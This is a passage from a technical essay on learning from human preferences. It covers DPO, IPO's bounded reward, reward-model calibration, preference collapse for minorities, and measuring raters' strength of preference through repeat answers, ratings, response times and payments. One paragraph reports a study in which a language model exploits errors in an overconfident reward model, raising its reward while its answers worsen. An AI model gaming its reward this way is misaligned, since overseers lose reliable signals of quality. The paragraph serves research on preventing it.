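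Piet's influence then depends on the method. Suppose x is the shorter response and he faces raters like Omar, who pick y 73% of the time. In a pooled model, the cap of one vote applies, so 2.16 raters like Omar balance him. With separate models, only the training recipe limits Piet's gap. If we add half a win to each side and take Omar's gap as 1, balancing Piet takes 3.0 raters like Omar when each rater has answered 10 times, 5.3 after 100 answers and 7.6 after 1,000.

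Averaging separate models therefore gives Piet more weight the longer he works, although his preference never changes. A stronger regulariser could limit his gap, but the developer would then be choosing his weight by hand. Pooling avoids this only by ignoring strength of preference at the limit. If every rater were like Piet, a pooled model of two responses would be a majority vote, the case where the guarantees that Gölz and colleagues derive for average utility are weakest.

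### Bounding the reward

A different remedy is to change what training maximises. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2023), by Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known version, mainly because of a problem with DPO. DPO uses the Bradley–Terry loss, but defines the reward gap as the change in the log odds of x over y between the original model and the trained one, divided by t. If the raters are unanimous, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training pushes the probability of y towards zero whatever the value of t, although t is supposed to control how far the model drifts. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) summarises the criticism as DPO overfitting when preferences are deterministic or nearly so, and ignoring the penalty for drift.

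Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), uses the probability of winning as the reward instead of its log odds. In the version that *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, a response's reward is its average chance of beating a response drawn from the original model. This reward always lies between 0 and 1. With only two responses, drawn equally often, and a response counted as tying with itself, the gap between x and y is

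p̄ − ½,

so it can never exceed one half. For a single rater this is the same quantity as the push that decides how much the rater adds to a pooled vote.

IPO reaches this result with a squared loss. For each recorded win of x over y, it penalises the squared difference between the change in the log odds of x over y and a fixed target, t/2. If everyone picks x, training stops when the change reaches t/2. If raters disagree, the targets t/2 and −t/2 average to t(p̄ − ½).

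The table gives the ideal results for a language model that starts out producing x and y equally often, with t = 10.

| Raters choosing x | Standard gap | Share of x after standard training | Bounded gap | Share of x after IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 88% | 0.05 | 62% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 99.98% | 0.20 | 88% |
| 90% | 2.20 | Over 99.99% | 0.40 | 98% |
| 100% | No finite value | 100% | 0.50 | 99.3% |

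A developer could get less extreme results from standard training by lowering t, so the columns don't show that IPO is better at a given setting. The bottom row shows the real difference, which is that no value of t keeps y in the output under standard training.

IPO also gives the same gap whether raters are pooled into one model or modeled separately and averaged, because the average of their pushes equals the push of their average probability. Piet's own gap is one half no matter how many times he answers.

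But a bounded reward still doesn't measure importance. The doubled word now gets a gap of 0.50 and the hospital advice 0.20. The ratio falls from 9 to 2.5, but the clean reply still beats the one with the advice that most raters want. The reward is an average win rate, or Borda score, so it also changes with the mix of responses being compared.

The fixed target also has drawbacks. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that the target can be too small to reverse the original model's ranking of two responses. Suppose the original model produces y 20 times as often as x, every rater prefers x, and t is 2. Training that exactly reaches the target multiplies the odds of x over y by e, or about 2.7, so the trained model still produces y about 7 times as often as x. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* adds that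 the loss controls only the ratio between the two responses. Both could become ten times less likely, with other responses taking their place, without changing the loss.

The early evidence for IPO was also slight, since Gheshlaghi Azar et al. showed that it beat DPO only on illustrative examples. It may now be used mainly in theory. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) relies on IPO because IPO's solution separates the effect of which responses people compare from the effect of the original model.

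Another approach keeps the Bradley–Terry loss but requires a wider gap on some pairs than on others. According to *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025), the standard loss treats all pairs alike regardless of the difference in quality, which makes it a poor fit for role-playing dialogue, where that difference varies a lot. The paper proposes a margin that adapts to each pair. Meta had used a simpler margin for Llama 2, based on the raters' scores. If a rater gave the chosen response 5 and the rejected one 2, a reward gap of 3 produced the same loss as a gap of 0 would without the margin. Lambert reports that Meta dropped the margin in Llama 3 because the improvements shrank as the models grew. A margin adds some information about strength of preference, but on unanimous pairs it only shifts the point from which the gap starts to grow.

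### Overconfident rewards and vanishing minorities

More recent work mostly tries to make the reward model represent uncertainty. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* that Bradley–Terry reward models are overconfident on pairs with inconsistent labels and on responses unlike those in the training data. A language model trained on these rewards learns to exploit the errors, so its reward rises while its answers get worse. Their model gives each response a distribution of rewards instead of a single number. In their tests, this let the language model keep improving for more training steps and reach a higher peak win rate.

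Zhang and colleagues also used distributions, trained on every annotator's answer, to find pairs that divide people. They report the probability of correctly telling a divided pair from an agreed one, where guessing scores 0.5. Their model scored 0.16 higher than standard reward models. Neither method can recover strength of preference from unanimous answers, because either a larger average difference or a smaller spread would predict the same choices.

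Developers can check for overconfidence by testing whether a model is calibrated, meaning that responses it gives an 80% chance of winning do win about 80% of the time. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) tested reward models on picking the best of four responses. Accurate models tended to be well calibrated, but the correlation was imperfect, so a good ranking doesn't guarantee gaps of the right size. Calibration is a useful test of whether a gap matches the share of people who agree, but a perfectly calibrated model would still give the doubled word a much larger gap than the hospital advice.

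The minority's preferred answer can nearly disappear even when all the gaps are finite and correct. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) works out the ideal result of RLHF or DPO for a population that disagrees about two outputs. The trained model's probability for each output is proportional to the original model's probability times the output's share of support raised to the power t, which is typically 10 or 100. At a power of 10, an answer preferred by 55% of people makes up 88% of responses, as in the table above. At a power of 100, the answer preferred by the other 45% appears about once in 500 million responses.

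*From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of these methods by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), describes the limiting case in which there is no penalty for drift. The best policy then always produces the response with the highest reward, however small the gap. The survey cites Xiao and colleagues, who named this effect preference collapse and showed that it most affects groups with few people in the data. Without the penalty, a tiny advantage from more consistent raters would decide the whole output.

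A model can also lose variety for reasons that have little to do with preferences. *ECHO* (2026) traces one kind of collapse, in which a model's vocabulary breaks down, to a shift in its internal state that is common to preferred and rejected responses. The loss barely penalises this shift because it depends on differences between responses. Across training runs, accuracy at ranking unseen pairs had a correlation of −0.78 with an outside judge's verdicts, so runs that ranked pairs more accurately tended to produce text that the judge rated lower. Hiding the shift from the loss and penalising it prevented the collapse for up to three times the usual amount of training.

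## Measuring noise and strength of preference separately

A reward gap reflects both how strongly raters prefer one option and how consistently they choose, and more comparisons of the usual kind don't separate the two. The cheapest extra evidence a developer can collect comes from asking the same person the same question twice.

### What a second answer shows

Suppose 100 raters compare x with y and 70 pick x. Each rater may pick x 70% of the time, or 70 of them may always pick x and the other 30 always pick y. Training assigns the same reward gap, 0.85, in both cases. The developer can tell them apart by asking everybody again. In the first case, each rater gives the same answer twice with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, while in the second, every rater does.

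*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) turns this into a measure of lasting disagreement. It takes the rate at which two different raters disagree and subtracts the rate at which one rater disagrees with their own earlier answer. The difference equals twice the variance of the raters' choice probabilities. In the example, two different raters disagree 42% of the time whether the raters waver or have fixed views. Raters who waver also disagree with themselves 42% of the time, so none of the disagreement is lasting. Raters with fixed views never disagree with themselves, so all of the disagreement is lasting.

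It may also be that 40 raters always want x, and the other 60 have no preference but choose at random because the form requires an answer. Again about 70 pick x, and this time 70% of the answers match when the question is repeated. But the same two figures arise if half the raters pick x 94.5% of the time and the other half 45.5%, with nobody indifferent. Repeating the question can't distinguish these cases, so the form also needs a "no preference" button. Saravanan and colleagues prove that single anonymous answers determine only the average preference, and that a developer needs both repeats and the button to determine the lasting disagreement and the share of people without a preference.

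In simulations, three groups of questions had the same average preferences but different causes of disagreement. The right response was to average out the noise in one group, to personalise in another, and to ask for more information in the third. A rule that used only single answers did little better than guessing, while one that also used repeats and the button reliably found the right response. The data were simulated to match the theory, so the test provides little evidence about real raters. The proof also assumes that a rater's two answers to the same question are independent. A rater who remembers the first answer will repeat it, which makes an uncertain preference look like a firm one.

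Shirali and colleagues improve training by using pairs of answers from the same person to estimate the variance between raters. This variance appears in their approximation of the pooled probability, so the estimate lets them correct part of the error without fitting a model to each rater.

However often the developer repeats a question, they learn only one number for each rater and pair, the probability that the rater chooses x. Ines and Ruth could each answer a million times and still choose x equally often, although Ines is steadier and Ruth cares more. Asking about other pairs doesn't help, because each new pair brings a new product βΔ and a new unknown Δ. With a thousand raters, 999 exchange rates between raters remain unknown.

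### Sorting anonymous raters into types

Researchers sometimes try to infer a few types of rater, each with its own rewards, from anonymous answers. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof by Qin and colleagues that identifying the mix of types requires rankings of at least three responses, so comparisons of two aren't enough.

Rankings can distinguish populations that look identical in anonymous pairwise comparisons. In a polarised population, half the raters rank three responses x, y, z, and the other half rank them z, y, x. In a mixed population, all six possible rankings are equally common. Every pair of responses splits 50–50 in both populations. But when each rater ranks all three responses, y never comes first in the polarised population and comes first a third of the time in the mixed one. Two comparisons known to come from the same person would also distinguish the populations. Among raters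 who prefer x to y, everyone in the polarised population prefers y to z, but only a third do in the mixed one.

The prospects are better if there are few types and each follows the Bradley–Terry model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, prove that a mixture of two such types is generically identifiable, meaning that comparisons determine the types except in a vanishingly small set of cases. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) contrasts this with strict identifiability, which allows no exceptions. One exception occurs when the two types have identical rewards, because it is then impossible to tell from any data how many raters belong to each.

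Counting equations shows how much data this takes. With n responses there are n(n − 1)/2 win rates, and each gives one equation. Two types have n − 1 reward gaps each, plus one number for their shares, for a total of 2n − 1 unknowns. At least five responses are therefore needed, which give ten equations for nine unknowns. By the same count, K types need at least 2K + 1 responses, so a hundred types would need 201 responses to one prompt, with every pair compared often enough to estimate its win rate. Reward-model data fall far short of this, since most pairs are compared only once.

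Longer rankings help, but they have limits. The usual model, Plackett–Luce, extends Bradley–Terry by choosing a winner, then a winner among the rest, and so on. The main positive theorem in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) requires at least six options, and the paper warns that people who fit such mixtures must be very careful in interpreting the results. Even a perfect fit doesn't determine each type's unit of utility, so rankings can show what each type prefers but not how strongly.

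### Ratings

To separate β from strength of preference, the developer needs a second measure of strength. Suppose Ines rates x 20 points above y on a scale from 0 to 100, and Omar rates y 40 points above x. Dividing each person's reward gap by their difference in points gives a β of 4/20 = 0.2 per point for Ines and 1/40 = 0.025 per point for Omar. If a point means the same to both of them, Omar's preference is twice as strong as Ines's, and she is eight times as consistent as he is.

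People use rating scales differently, so a point may not. *PEBS* corrects for this by fitting a line for each rater:

score = a × reward + b + error.

The reward comes from one model trained on everybody's comparisons. The slope a is how many points the rater's score rises per unit of reward, and the offset b is the rater's score for a response with a reward of zero. Estimates of a and b are poor for a rater with few scores, so the method moves them towards the population average, more so the fewer scores there are.

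On the PRISM scores of 1,394 raters, the typical error in predicting a held-out score was 25.5 points with one line for everybody and 23.3 with a corrected line for each rater, a reduction of 8.58%. The reduction was 7.55% when the held-out scores were each rater's latest. The method needs at least five ratings per person to beat the single line, and even then it predicted worse than the single line for 28.1% of raters.

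Most of the improvement is unrelated to strength of preference. Correcting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, and correcting only the slopes reduced it by 0.74%. An offset shifts a rater's scores for x and y equally, so it cancels when the two are compared. The correction also doesn't change which response scores higher for a rater, provided the slope is positive. The model ranked 68.3% of pairs correctly with or without it.

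The slopes could in principle reflect how much raters care, but they are hard to interpret. A rater with a shallow slope may care little, may avoid the ends of the scale, or may want something other than what the shared reward measures. *PEBS* attributes most of the variation in slopes on PRISM to differences in what raters value, not to noise in their ratings. It doesn't test whether raters with steep slopes care more.

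A developer who uses ratings as a yardstick must therefore assume either that a point means the same for every rater or that all raters care equally overall. Under the first assumption, Omar's 40 points outweigh Ines's 20. Under the second, the developer corrects for differences in spread, so if Omar's scores are twice as spread out as Ines's on everything, the two tie. A developer who equalises each rater's range makes the second assumption directly, and the method that Freedman builds on does something similar by requiring each rater's weights to sum to one.

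### Response times

People usually take longer over close decisions. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) uses response times to learn about preferences without assuming a particular shape for the noise. The paper starts from a problem worse than the one about units. Suppose x seems better to a rater by 1 unit on 70% of occasions, and y seems better by 3 units on the other 30%. The rater picks x 70% of the time, although y is better by 0.2 units on average. Logit and probit models rule this out by assuming symmetric noise, but choices alone can't test that assumption.

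Response times can help, because the rater in this example would pick y quickly, on the occasions when it seems much better. If the choices of y are not too fast, this explanation fails. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer prove that someone who picks x with probability p above one half must prefer x, or at least not prefer y, if at every time t

F_y(t) ≤ (p/(1 − p)) × F_x(t),

where F_x(t) is the share of the choices of x made within t seconds, and F_y(t) is the same for y. With p at 70% the multiplier is 2.33, so if 10% of the choices of x come within two seconds, at most 23% of the choices of y may.

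If the noise is symmetric, response times can also show how strong a preference is. Suppose a person chooses the preferred option with probability p, and the average difference in value between the two options is Δ. The momentary difference then exceeds 2Δ exactly as often as it falls below zero, which is 1 − p of the time. Because people choose faster when the difference is larger, the fastest (1 − p)/p of the choices of the preferred option are those where it seemed better by more than 2Δ. The response time at the (1 − p)/p percentile of these choices is therefore the time the person takes when the momentary difference is exactly 2Δ, however noisy they are.

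This seems to be what the developer needs. In the Bradley–Terry model, the percentile is e^(−gap). Suppose that a decision, excluding reading time, takes 10 seconds divided by the momentary difference in utility.

| Rater | Utility difference | β | Reward gap | Percentile to use | Time at that percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1.8 | 5 seconds |
| Omar | 1 | 1 | 1 | 36.8 | 5 seconds |
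| Ruth | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1.8 | 1.25 seconds |

Ines and Ruth give the same answers in the same proportions, but Ruth's time is shorter. Omar's matches Ines's although he is far noisier.

This assumes that all three turn differences in utility into seconds in the same way. If Omar were slower, taking 20 seconds divided by the difference, his time would be 10 seconds and he would appear to care half as much as Ines. A rater who reads slowly in a third language would seem indifferent, and one who quickly picks whichever response has more headings would seem to have strong preferences. The 1.8th percentile is also hard to estimate reliably. If Ines answered the same question 100 times, it would be roughly her second-fastest choice of x, and very fast answers are often careless clicks.

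*Who Likes It More?* (Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, 2025) adapts the method to surveys in which each person answers a question once. The adapted method compares groups, such as men and women, and shows when one group prefers an option more strongly than another. It also assumes that both groups have the same link between utility and response time, and that their utilities are in comparable units. The analysis excludes answers given in under a second and the fastest 5% of the rest. This is sensible for a survey, but it would remove the data that the percentile method needs from someone as consistent as Ines.

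Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani tested the method, which combines response times with the share of people who choose each option, on 1,102 people in the UK. Participants rated 18 charities and two political parties, and separately decided, for each one, whether to keep £4 or give half of it away. For 13 of the 20 organisations, people who rated the organisation above the median showed a stronger preference for donating than those who rated it below, and the other seven showed no clear difference. This is encouraging, but the shares alone usually led to the same conclusion, so it is hard to tell how much the response times contributed. In a second survey, of 1,202 people, the method contradicted differences that the shares alone suggested on almost 40% of the questions. The researchers suspect that people gave the socially acceptable answer in several of these cases.

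In another online survey, Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer (2023) confirmed that people answer faster when they feel more strongly. One way they have adjusted for slow readers is to divide each person's response time by that person's time on a control question. This replaces the assumption that everyone is equally fast with the assumption that the control question is equally easy for everyone.

Response times have also been used in reward modelling. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, study a transformer, the type of network behind language models, that adapts to a new rater from examples of that rater's choices. They prove that with comparisons alone it mispredicts some new raters however many examples it sees, and report that adding response times solves the problem. The proof covers a simplified network with a single layer. Given enough varied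 comparisons from one rater, ordinary logistic regression would recover that rater's rewards without response times, though still in units of the rater's noise. The limit therefore comes from the network rather than the comparisons.

### Money, effort and anchor items

A developer could instead ask what raters would give up to get the response they prefer. The donation questions did this with real money, since the researchers carried out one of each participant's 20 decisions. To get an amount rather than a yes or no, a researcher can ask the most a rater would pay for the preferred response and then draw a price at random. If the price is below the stated maximum, the rater pays it and gets that response. Otherwise, the rater pays nothing and gets the other response. Under this rule, a rater can't gain by misstating the maximum and may end up worse off.

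The amount a rater would pay depends on what a pound is worth to them, though not on how they use a scale or how fast they read. Suppose Ines would pay up to £3 for x and Omar up to £2 for y. Ines cares more in pounds, but if she earns £90,000, he earns £30,000, and a pound matters in inverse proportion to income, then Omar cares twice as much. Asking raters to offer effort instead, such as extra minutes of a dull task, avoids the question of income but assumes that a dull minute is equally unpleasant for everyone. Both methods also need raters with something at stake. Someone who judges answers to a stranger's tax question may sensibly offer nothing for the better one.

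Anchor items are comparisons that the developer assumes matter equally to everybody. Suppose the anchor is a choice between a clear answer and a slightly muddled one, and the reward gap is 2 for Ines and 0.5 for Omar. If both care equally about clarity, her β is four times his. Her gap between x and y is 4 and his is 1, so dividing each by that person's anchor gap gives 2 anchor units for both, and they tie.

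Good anchors are hard to find because an anchor has to matter equally to every rater and still be subtle enough that raters sometimes make mistakes. The differences that most plausibly matter equally to everyone, such as that between a correct dose of medicine and a fatal one, are those on which nobody wavers, and a rater who never wavers gives no finite estimate of the gap. People may well care differently about subtler differences. An anchor also works only if a rater's β is the same for it as for the other comparisons.

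A developer can also use a perceptual task to measure noise, by assuming that each rater is equally consistent across tasks instead of assuming that raters care equally. In Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani's survey, 74% of people correctly picked the longer of two lines that differed by 6%, so that difference was about one just-noticeable difference (JND) for the group. Repeating the task many times would give each rater's own JND. But a rater who compares line lengths consistently may not judge prose as consistently.

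### A study of raters

A study could already test whether more consistent raters of AI answers also have stronger preferences. If the correlation were 0.2, about 200 raters would be enough to detect it in four studies out of five. With only ten raters, the observed correlation would have to be about 0.63 to be statistically significant.

Each rater would submit questions they want answered and see two AI answers to each. They would compare 40 pairs on four occasions, several days apart, with the order of the answers shuffled and a "no preference" button. At a minute per comparison, this would take each rater about two hours and forty minutes. Some pairs should have headings added to the answer the rater would otherwise probably reject, to expose raters who follow a formatting rule. Ten of the pairs would be the same for every rater, to serve as anchors.

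On a separate day, raters would say how strongly they prefer one answer in each pair, on a scale from 0 to 100, and how much of a £5 bonus they would pay to receive that answer. The researchers would carry out one randomly chosen payment decision for each rater. They would also record each rater's response times, reading speed, income and accuracy on the line task.

Four answers are too few to estimate a gap for a single pair, and many raters will choose the same answer all four times. The researchers should therefore calculate how often each rater agrees with their own earlier answers across all the pairs, and convert that rate into a typical gap. They would then check whether each rater chooses more consistently on the pairs they would pay more for. If not, the payments are probably not measuring strength of preference, and there is no point in using them to compare people.

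To test the between-person claim, the researchers would plot the logarithm of each rater's average payment against the logarithm of that rater's typical gap and fit a line. If β is the same for everybody, the slope is 1, and a rater with four times the gap pays four times as much. If raters differ only in β, the slope is 0. Random errors in the estimated gaps would pull the slope towards 0, so the researchers should estimate each rater's gap twice, once from each half of the pairs, and use the agreement between the two estimates to correct the slope.

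A slope of one half could mean that β and strength of preference vary independently and by equal amounts, or that people who care more also read more carefully. The line task helps distinguish these explanations, because caring about an answer doesn't make a rater better at seeing the lines. If consistency on the lines predicts consistency on the answers, part of the difference between raters is probably how consistent they are in general.

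The researchers would repeat the analysis using the ratings, the response times, the anchors and income-adjusted payments. Each measure rests on its own assumption about how to compare people, and these assumptions fail for different reasons. Wealth distorts payments, reading speed distorts response times, and people's habits in using scales distort ratings. Similar slopes from all the measures would be much better evidence than any one slope. If payments gave a slope of 0.8 and response times a slope of 0.1, the developer would know that the answer depends on which assumption they make.

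Even complete agreement among payments, ratings, response times and anchors wouldn't refute List's sceptic, who could still suppose that one person's feelings show less in every outward sign. But the sceptic would then have to explain why all four understate that person's feelings by the same factor.
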